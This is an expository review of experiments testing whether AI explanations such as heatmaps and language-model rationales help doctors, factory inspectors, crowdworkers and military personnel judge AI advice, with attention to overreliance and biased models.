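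A more direct review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), collected 68 studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared the maps with no explanation. Of these 47, 26 found a benefit for at least one measure or group of images, 14 found a harm and 33 found no effect. The counts overlap because many studies reported mixed results. They also treat a weak result in one condition the same as a strong and consistent one, and only about half of all 68 studies reported any statistical tests.

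The results are clearer when grouped by task than when totalled. Saliency maps were most consistently useful when people had to find out whether an AI had learned to rely on something it should not, such as a flaw in the data. They seldom helped people decide what was in a picture. Two studies reported a benefit for ordinary photographs, but they compared the maps only with random guessing or randomly chosen parts of the image, which are very weak baselines. The maps also helped people learn to tell similar species apart when used as feedback during training.

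Müller also found that saliency maps tended to help with the AI's wrong predictions when people were judging the AI, but when they were judging the image, any help was usually confined to cases where the AI was already right. The maps may therefore be more useful to an engineer testing a threat classifier than to the operator deciding about one aircraft. Müller cites a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered many kinds of explanation. It found that people given the AI's recommendation with an explanation did better than people working alone, but it found no benefit over the recommendation without an explanation, just as in the income experiment.

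### Low stakes, long sessions and too many errors

Critics of these experiments point out that the participants had almost no money at stake. Alufaisan's and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants received a flat fee, and the Munich study added one penny for each correct answer. People may not bother to read explanations for so little money. In one of the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze, and overreliance fell when the pay was higher. Explanations still reduced overreliance there. Low pay therefore probably exaggerates how often people accept wrong advice, but it is less clear that it hides a benefit of explanations. On the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues offered an extra bonus to people who were right more than 90% of the time. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus just by copying it, and explanations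 still did not help.

The sessions were also long and repetitive. Crowdworkers in the review experiment judged 50 texts at about 17 seconds each. Alufaisan and colleagues asked for 60 decisions, including practice, which took a typical person 18 minutes. Zhang and colleagues kept their study short because they thought fatigue might increase over-reliance on the AI. Fatigue would also affect the group without explanations, but it could hide a benefit of explanations that depends on careful reading.

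Immediate feedback may also distort the results, because it can let people adjust their trust faster than an air-defence operator or a judge could at work. In the review experiment, one participant stopped taking the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers, while another began to copy it every time after making several mistakes alone.

The most serious distortion may come from the AI's high error rates. The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, 26% of the biographies and 35% of the exam questions. Researchers need these high rates because they can measure overreliance only when the AI is wrong. A participant would have to make about 250 decisions to encounter five mistakes from a system that errs 2% of the time.

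The same explanation can help or harm depending on the AI's error rate. Suppose an explanation makes people more sceptical, so that they follow 40% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, but also 88% of right ones instead of 90%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the explanation prevents 4 mistakes per 100 decisions and causes 1.6 new ones. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the explanation prevents 0.4 and causes almost 2. The pattern reverses for a persuasive explanation, as in the earlier storm example.

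Some experiments may also count a sensible choice as an error, as Hullman and colleagues warned. Suppose someone reading an ambiguous biography has narrowed the subject's occupation down to surgeon or physician and is 55% sure of surgeon. The AI suggests physician. If it is right 74% of the time on such choices, as it was overall in the Munich study, and its errors are unrelated to the reader's, then the chance that the subject is a physician rises from 45% to about 70%. The reader should switch to physician, but if the subject is a surgeon, researchers would count the switch as overreliance.

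Some of the rise in overreliance on the AI for hard biographies could therefore be good judgement by people who had little else to go on. The Munich researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, so they could not work out exactly how far to trust it. The mazes avoid part of this problem because anyone willing to trace the path can check for certain whether the AI is wrong. But explanations also have the best chance of helping on tasks whose answers can be checked this way.

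## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Professionals can check some things that crowdworkers cannot. When a heatmap (or saliency map) highlights part of a chest X-ray, a layperson learns only which area affected the score most. A radiologist can examine that area and judge whether the shadow there is a tumour or a blood vessel. But a good radiologist might have examined it anyway, in which case the heatmap adds nothing.

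### Heatmaps from biased models

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each reviewed the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays.

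Some predictions came from a sound model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model was more likely to predict pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and another was more likely to predict heart failure if the patient was obese.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Sound model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
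| Sound model, prediction and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* draws the natural conclusion from the last two rows. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of them. Chance could explain even that recovery, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A gain of 7.2 points would still have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

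However, the heatmaps don't seem to have done any harm. If we take the averages at face value, a hospital using the predictions without heatmaps would be better off without the AI once more than about 20% of its cases were like the biased ones. With heatmaps, that limit would rise to about 33%. The difference between the two limits is as uncertain as the averages used to calculate them.

In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour, the first author, explains that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A heatmap shows where on the X-ray the score came from, but not what the model found there. A model that has detected heart failure should produce a bright patch over the heart, but a model reacting to the patient's weight could produce one too. A patch over the ribs or body fat would be more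 suspicious, but mainly to someone who knew that a neural network can estimate age or weight from them.

Bias is also a pattern across patients, and each clinician saw only a few of the biased predictions. An engineer comparing a hundred heatmaps from older patients would be much more likely to notice it. This fits Müller's finding that saliency maps help most when people are looking for flaws in a model, which these clinicians had not been asked to do.

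### Factory inspectors and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. It reports two experiments in which every participant received an AI's score and about half, chosen at random, also received a heatmap.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components. The AI gave each product a quality score from 0 to 100, and the heatmap marked where the defect might be. All the workers could compare each product with a picture of a faultless one, as they do in their normal work. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions.

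The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on defective items and accuracy on sound ones. When defects are rare, this measure prevents people from scoring well by calling every item sound.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory: right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory: wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% |
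| Radiology: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiology: right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiology: wrong predictions followed | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The heatmap reduced both overreliance and underreliance in the factory, so by the earlier accuracy formula it would have helped regardless of how often the AI was right. It also didn't slow workers down, because they could compare the spot it marked as defective with the same spot on the faultless product. Workers in both groups spent about five seconds on each picture.

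The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, though, only slightly below the 96.3% that workers achieved with heatmaps. About three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did beat the AI. Workers who saw only the score did much worse than the AI, so much of the heatmaps' benefit came from stopping people from overruling an AI that was usually right.

The radiologists' gain in accuracy is less reassuring because, with heatmaps, they followed more of the AI's predictions, including more of the wrong ones. At the rates they followed right and wrong predictions, heatmaps raise accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. This AI easily met that condition, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, but a model as unreliable as Jabbour's biased ones might not.

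Even so, the gain was worth having, however one weighs a missed lesion against a false alarm. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions on average, so the whole improvement came from X-rays without lesions. The published averages imply that false alarms on those X-rays fell from about 32 in 100 to 23, so fewer patients would have been sent for unnecessary follow-up tests.

### Smaller gains and greater confidence

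Other clinical studies have found less benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also saw the map last, so practice may have contributed to that small gain.

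A positive result can also depend on leaving out the AI's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) gave participants only correct advice, so it could not detect overreliance.

Explanations can affect confidence more than accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), dermatologists saw an AI's diagnoses with and without the kind of reasons they use themselves, such as an irregular border. With the reasons, they were more confident in their own diagnoses and trusted the AI more, but they were not significantly more accurate.

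Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller but unusually realistic study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. They asked eight sleep specialists to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing conditions such as sleep apnoea. Each participant worked through about twelve hours of recordings, sometimes alone, sometimes with an opaque AI and sometimes with a transparent version that showed its confidence, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and the signals that had contributed most. The AI's suggestions appeared either from the start or only after the participant had made a first pass.

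When participants used the AI to review a first pass, the transparent version improved the accuracy of individual markings by a median of about 30% over the opaque one. Seven of the eight participants said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. But most preferred using the AI from the start, which was faster, even though using it afterwards gave more accurate counts. Professionals' preferences are therefore an unreliable guide to what makes them accurate, even when they know the task well.

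Besides the small sample, two features of the study make the 30% gain hard to interpret. The transparent version added a confidence display as well as an explanation, and either could have produced the gain. The researchers also judged accuracy partly against the clinical standard used to train the AI. Sleep specialists often disagree about arousals, especially if they work at different institutions, so participants could do better on this measure just by marking arousals the way the AI does. Because of this disagreement, no single figure can describe how often the AI was right.

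### Written rationales from language models

Two recent trials gave clinicians explanations in sentences. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; trial published in Nature Medicine, August 2026) tested both the public and doctors. It compared a prediction and its confidence alone with three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar images, and a rationale by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V wrote reasons to support a diagnosis made by a different network, so the rationale could not be a record of how that network had reached its answer.

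The 623 laypeople judged whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. When it was right, the bare prediction raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and the rationale raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, the bare prediction lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points and the rationale lowered it by 21.1. If all mistakes are equally bad, the rationale is therefore better than the bare prediction only when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

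In one case, the network misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. This was plausible from the photograph, and a layperson had no way to know that harmless moles can look like this too. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, the rationales also often made people more confident in its answer, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making* (2026).

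The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with a rationale raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, with or without a rationale, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise.

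That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, so they could replace their own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer and their score wouldn't change. The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and seemed to defer to the AI more. The researchers counted people as deferential if they answered incorrectly on every case the AI got wrong. Each physician saw two or three such cases, so with an 11.5% chance of getting each one right, about three-quarters of physicians would meet that definition without ever deferring.

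The physicians also made poor use of an AI that was much better than they were at this task. With its help, their first choice was right in only about 33% of cases. One of their three choices was right in about 60%, which suggests that many wrote down the AI's answer but ranked it second or third. Their scepticism protected them from some of the AI's mistakes, but it also led them to rank many correct answers too low.

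Rationales helped the physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales, compared with 0.08 without any AI. All of the physicians could still have been overconfident, because a correlation shows only that the more confident ones tended to be right more often. But their confidence would be more useful to a colleague deciding whose diagnosis to trust than it was without AI.

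*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result for specialists. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received either a short diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. Those given the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short diagnosis.

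Some of the 7.2 points came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to explain its answer step by step also changed its diagnoses, which were correct in 80% of cases instead of 75%. Since the radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, the extra correct diagnoses could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every version, the step-by-step group was right 94.0% of the time and the short-version group 89.6%. That difference was not statistically significant, although dropping cases also made a real effect harder to detect. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice, the step-by-step group still did better.

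The step-by-step explanations did little to reduce overreliance compared with a shorter answer, while the list of five diagnoses seems to have increased it. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30% of the time and the top diagnosis on the list 80% of the time. They followed wrong advice in the short version 31% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped radiologists recognise mistakes, but this seems right only in comparison with the list. They also think a list of five possibilities may look complete and discourage people from considering a sixth.

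### Screening entries to an innovation contest

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a decision that depends partly on opinion, whereas medical cases usually have a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet. MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, had received 48 proposals for improving access to health care, and 228 screeners had to decide which should advance to the next round. Only 72 counted as experts, because they were MIT Solve's employees, sponsors or reviewers. The other 156 were community volunteers, although some later accounts describe all 228 as experienced.

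Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports an experiment in which screeners decided whether proposals should pass. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's verdict, and some saw the verdict with a written rationale. Screeners who saw the verdict agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without the rationale, while those who did not see it reached the same decision 54% of the time.

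The rationales had the most influence where screeners were least able to check them. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, seeing a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners agreed. When the grounds were a matter of judgement, screeners agreed 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. For example, a screener can check the application for a working prototype, but can't settle from the application whether the idea is innovative enough.

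Records of mouse movements also suggest this. Screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's factual objections were more likely to overrule them, especially if they had a rationale. They may have found mistakes by looking more closely, or they may already have disagreed and been looking for reasons to say so.

The researchers assessed the decisions by comparing them with those of four human experts. Their conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that both AI groups did better than people working alone, but that adding rationales to the AI's verdicts brought no further improvement. A later version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that only the bare verdicts improved decisions. Screeners who saw rationales rejected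 more of the proposals that the four experts would have kept. The paper attributes this to the rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Experts and volunteers responded to the rationales in much the same way, whereas in the dermatology trial doctors resisted wrong advice and laypeople did not. The results may differ because working for or sponsoring MIT Solve is a rough measure of expertise, and because even a real expert on innovation has no sure way to tell which early ideas will succeed. Four other experts might have chosen different proposals, so some of the supposed mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements.

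### How checkable the answers were, and how often the AI was wrong

The table compares people who received an explanation with the AI's advice to people who received the advice alone. For the difficult scans, the second group received a much shorter explanation instead of none.

| Task | What a professional could check | How often the AI was right | Effect of the explanation on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
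| Electronic products | Marked spot against a faultless product | 96% (balanced) | +7.7 points |
| Lung lesions | Marked area of the X-ray | 82% (balanced) | +4.7 points |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | Marked area, but not the reason for it | Biased by design | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Skin disease | Described features in a photograph | 79% | −8.1 points, not significant |
| Difficult scans | Reasoning against the scan and case notes | 75–80% | +7.2 points, partly from better advice |
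| Contest entries | Facts in the proposal, but not its promise | No agreed answer | No improvement |

The largest gain came where the AI's output was easiest to check, as Fok and Weld's argument predicts. The factory heatmap worked much like the highlighted path through a maze, except that the workers were doing their real job with a real AI. The radiologists could also look at the marked area, but a faint shadow may remain ambiguous however long they look. Unlike the factory workers, they followed more of the AI's mistakes.

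Error rates cannot explain the whole pattern. The physicians looking at skin disease and the radiologists with difficult scans had similarly accurate AIs, but explanations seemed to help only the radiologists. Explanations can also be useful when an AI is not often wrong, as in the factory, which had the most accurate AI of all.

Still, none of these experiments varied the ease of checking and the AI's accuracy independently, so their effects are hard to separate. Heatmaps usually mark real defects when the model is accurate, but often direct people to the wrong place when it is poor. The factory workers may have done well because their heatmaps were easy to check, because the heatmaps were usually right, or both. A factory could test the two factors separately by giving only some workers the picture of a faultless product, then repeating the experiment with a less accurate model.

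Most of these tests also removed checks that professionals normally have. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw only a photograph, without the patient's age or medical history. In a clinic they could have felt the rash and asked how long it had been there and whether the patient had recently been bitten by a tick. If the AI had suggested Lyme disease, its rationale could have prompted them to ask about ticks, which could have given them evidence that was in neither the photograph nor the AI's answer.

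## Experiments on military identification and targeting

Soldiers may treat AI advice differently from doctors, who can often order another test, and from crowdworkers, who have little to lose. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends, but for years they had very little direct evidence. Several teams have now tested military personnel. Most measured how readily participants accept AI advice, and only a few varied the explanation to test its effect.

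### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

The largest of these projects is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. This was especially true when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

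More detailed information removed the gap. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, calls the added details "explainable AI" features and reports that they led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, although early press reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza, had described operators approving its targets within seconds.

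The experiments measured approval, so they can't show whether explanations prevented wrong strikes. Suppose an AI proposes 100 strikes, 70 on military targets and 30 on civilians it has misidentified. Officers approve 50 of them, but they would have approved 60 if human analysts had made the same proposals. With a detailed explanation, they approve 60 of the AI's proposals too. The approval rate would be 60% whether the ten extra strikes all hit military targets, in which case the explanation corrected underreliance, or all hit civilians, in which case it caused ten wrong strikes.

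Approving fewer of the AI's proposals is also not necessarily a mistake. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right about 92% of targets and the AI about 85%. If a wrong strike is *k* times as bad as a missed target, the officer should approve only when the chance that the target is genuine is above:

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

When *k* is 4, the limit is 80%, and the officer approves proposals from both sources. When the risk to civilians raises *k* to 9, the limit is 90%, and the officer approves only the analysts' proposals. A gap in approval rates when collateral damage is high could therefore come from ordinary caution and a modest difference in expected accuracy. It is algorithm aversion only if the officer is wrong about the AI's accuracy, which can't be determined from approval rates.

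Officers can also prefer human sources and still rely too much on an AI. For example, if they approved 28 of 30 wrong proposals from analysts and 25 of 30 from an AI, they would be trusting the AI less but still approving most of its mistakes.

The content of the extra detail also matters. An officer who is told that the system relied on phone records has an explanation, but one who sees the records also has evidence about the target, which might improve the decision even if no AI were involved. The earlier result about ideal reasoners applies only to an explanation that adds no information to what the officer already has.

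Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about automation bias. In one of the essay's illustrations, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 60% of the human-identified targets and only 50% of the AI-generated ones, they would approve 60 and 9,125 strikes respectively. If 5% of those strikes were wrong, the human process would produce 3 wrong strikes and the AI about 456. Scepticism about each recommendation does little to limit the total number of mistakes when there are so many more recommendations.

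### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task with a known answer. Participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The clues were the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail.

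After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Under both descriptions, they chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice was right about half the time.

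In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

This reading is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only when the first answer was right. Participants had correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate at which participants changed their answers by less than two percentage points.

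In May 2025, the same researchers and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, gave the task to 236 cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

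| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the trials counted. The trial totals are about what they would be if they included every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. Only about half of these rounds gave participants a chance to follow wrong advice, so the estimates in the last row are about twice as high. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

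The figures for right advice probably aren't strong evidence of underreliance. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have come with right advice. If all 229 trials without a switch were rejections, the cadets rejected right advice 89% of the time. But they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those trials they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

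The lower rate of overreliance is better evidence, although the two groups differed in more than military training. The civilians took the survey in 2022, came from nine countries and got only 52% of the practice aircraft right. People who are good at a task have less reason to copy someone else's answer. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but they could not assign people to West Point at random. Cadets may also have taken a military task more seriously, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

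Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but this could not make them more accurate, because the "tested" advice was wrong just as often as the other advice.

In both versions of the task, participants saw a label and a sentence about testing but no explanation, so the results describe how people respond to unexplained advice. They may also understate overreliance in the field. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a classifier correctly identify 95 tracks in a row has much more reason to stop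 checking than someone whose adviser is wrong half the time.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested vision AI, which identifies and labels objects on a screen, with officer cadets in Australia who had to decide whether to shoot. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a stranger appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. The researchers gave some clips labels that imitated an AI's, some of which were wrong, and left the other clips unlabelled.

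Fifty-four cadets saw clear footage in August 2024, and the labels made no measurable difference. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so in September they showed darker, blurred footage to 27 other cadets. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Footage | Right label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

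None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. But with so few cadets, the margin of error on a difference between two types of label was at least 8 percentage points for the clear footage and 12 for the blurred footage. The experiment could easily have missed a valuable effect, such as a label preventing one wrong shot in 20.

The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong half the time by design and so no more informative than a coin toss. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first obvious mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues see this as evidence that trust in AI is fragile, but distrust was also the correct response to labels this poor. They suggest using labels that are right 80% of the time in future experiments, which would be a much better test of whether soldiers can benefit from a useful but imperfect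 system.

The most common serious mistake was shooting a man in uniform who was holding a camera, and the labels had little to do with it. The camera, which was the harmless object in one set of clips, was oddly shaped. On clear footage with a wrong label, the researchers' statistical model gives cadets a 94% chance of deciding correctly when the man has a rifle, but only a 32% chance when he has the camera. Correcting the label made no difference in the model. The researchers describe the cadets as hesitant to fire, but this result suggests the opposite.

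Cadets' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Most felt they had made the right decision even when they hadn't. Those who saw blurred footage were more confident than those who saw clear footage, but were right about 8 percentage points less often. In the blurred round, cadets said in 45% of responses about wrong labels that the label had made the decision worse. Yet cadets were slightly more accurate with wrong labels than with right ones, though the difference was probably due to chance.

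A label names an object without giving a reason, so this experiment did not test explanations. If the label had come with an explanation, such as an outline around the lens, a cadet might have looked at the camera again. An experiment could measure whether cadets would do so in time.

### Heatmaps for sonar and explanations for drone alerts

Naval mine hunting is one of the few military tasks on which researchers have compared AI advice with and without an explanation. Operators study sonar images of the seabed and decide whether an object is a mine or something harmless, such as a rock. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) reports tests with several levels of help, from none to an AI's classification with a heatmap. The heatmaps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications, though half of the operators saw some use in them.

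*A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, an earlier paper on these tests, lists false alarms and time taken among its measures. A false alarm can send a diver or an underwater robot to inspect a rock, and extra seconds on each image add up over a survey of thousands.

Heatmaps helped the Siemens factory workers but not the sonar operators, perhaps because the AI's judgments are harder to check in sonar images. A sonar operator has no image of the same patch of seabed without the mine to compare against, and a heatmap over a blurry shape mostly shows that the AI was responding to the shape.

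*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting explanations. The 57 participants had experience with AI but were not soldiers. They reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, judging each one before and after using the system. A third saw only the AI's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The rest could question a chatbot that drew on the same information and answered in sentences.

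| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate. But the AI was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. People with the chatbot scored about 70%, and people with the dashboard scored slightly higher. Much of their gain over the group without explanations could therefore have come from accepting more of the AI's verdicts, as with the random highlights on hotel reviews.

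The last row shows that people who had correctly judged an alert switched to the AI's wrong answer 43% of the time without explanations and 89% of the time with the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made the AI's verdict easier to accept and left people less inclined to look at the underlying data.

The comparison between the dashboard and the chatbot is less certain. Each group had only 19 people, who varied widely, and the differences in the second and fourth rows are small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and a newer model might give better or more persuasive answers. Participants rated their trust in the two interfaces almost identically, at 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot.

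The researchers also chose alerts for which the AI's stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right. This forced people to use the explanations, but it removed a cue that operators of a well-calibrated system would have. When the AI is wrong, people may therefore do better in practice than they did in the experiment.

A more encouraging study from the US National Intelligence University (Hood, 2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI gave more explainable recommendations, though they engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations were for computer interface settings, so a bad one was much less serious than a wrong target, and people could try a setting before deciding whether to keep it.

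### What officers say they trust

Senior officers influence which systems an army buys and how it trains people to use them. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many of the country's future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a product at once to find out which ones affect people's opinions.

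Each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and independence from human control, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated it. After each one, the officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Officers' average trust was 0.59 for the least precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was not fully autonomous. International regulation also increased trust. These preferences suggest that officers consider a system's performance and the consequences of its mistakes, rather than simply liking or disliking AI.

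Explainability was not one of the nine features, so the survey can't show whether officers would trust an explainable system more, or how much precision they would give up to get one. Adding it as a tenth feature would have been easy, but the survey would still measure only what officers say about an imagined technology. The Australian cadets said that labels had affected their decisions, but the labels had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

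Lushenko's results also fit Wood's argument that operators can rely on a system they know to be predictable without understanding how it works. But in an experiment, a researcher can tell participants that a technology is precise. An officer in a real war would have to judge its precision from tests, which may not have covered the conditions the officer faces.

### Claims still untested on soldiers

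Short experiments provide direct evidence that soldiers do not simply approve whatever an AI recommends. Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on information from AI than from people, and West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice that they could check. There is also direct evidence that detailed information makes soldiers more willing to act on AI recommendations.

Much less evidence supports the claim that explanations help soldiers reject wrong recommendations. The Israeli experiments measured approval, the American and Australian ones gave cadets no explanations, and the heatmaps for mine hunting brought no improvement. The best results in favour of explanations come from studies of factory workers and radiologists. The warning that fluent explanations increase overreliance also rests mainly on studies of people other than soldiers, such as laypeople who judged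 skin marks and participants who reviewed drone alerts.

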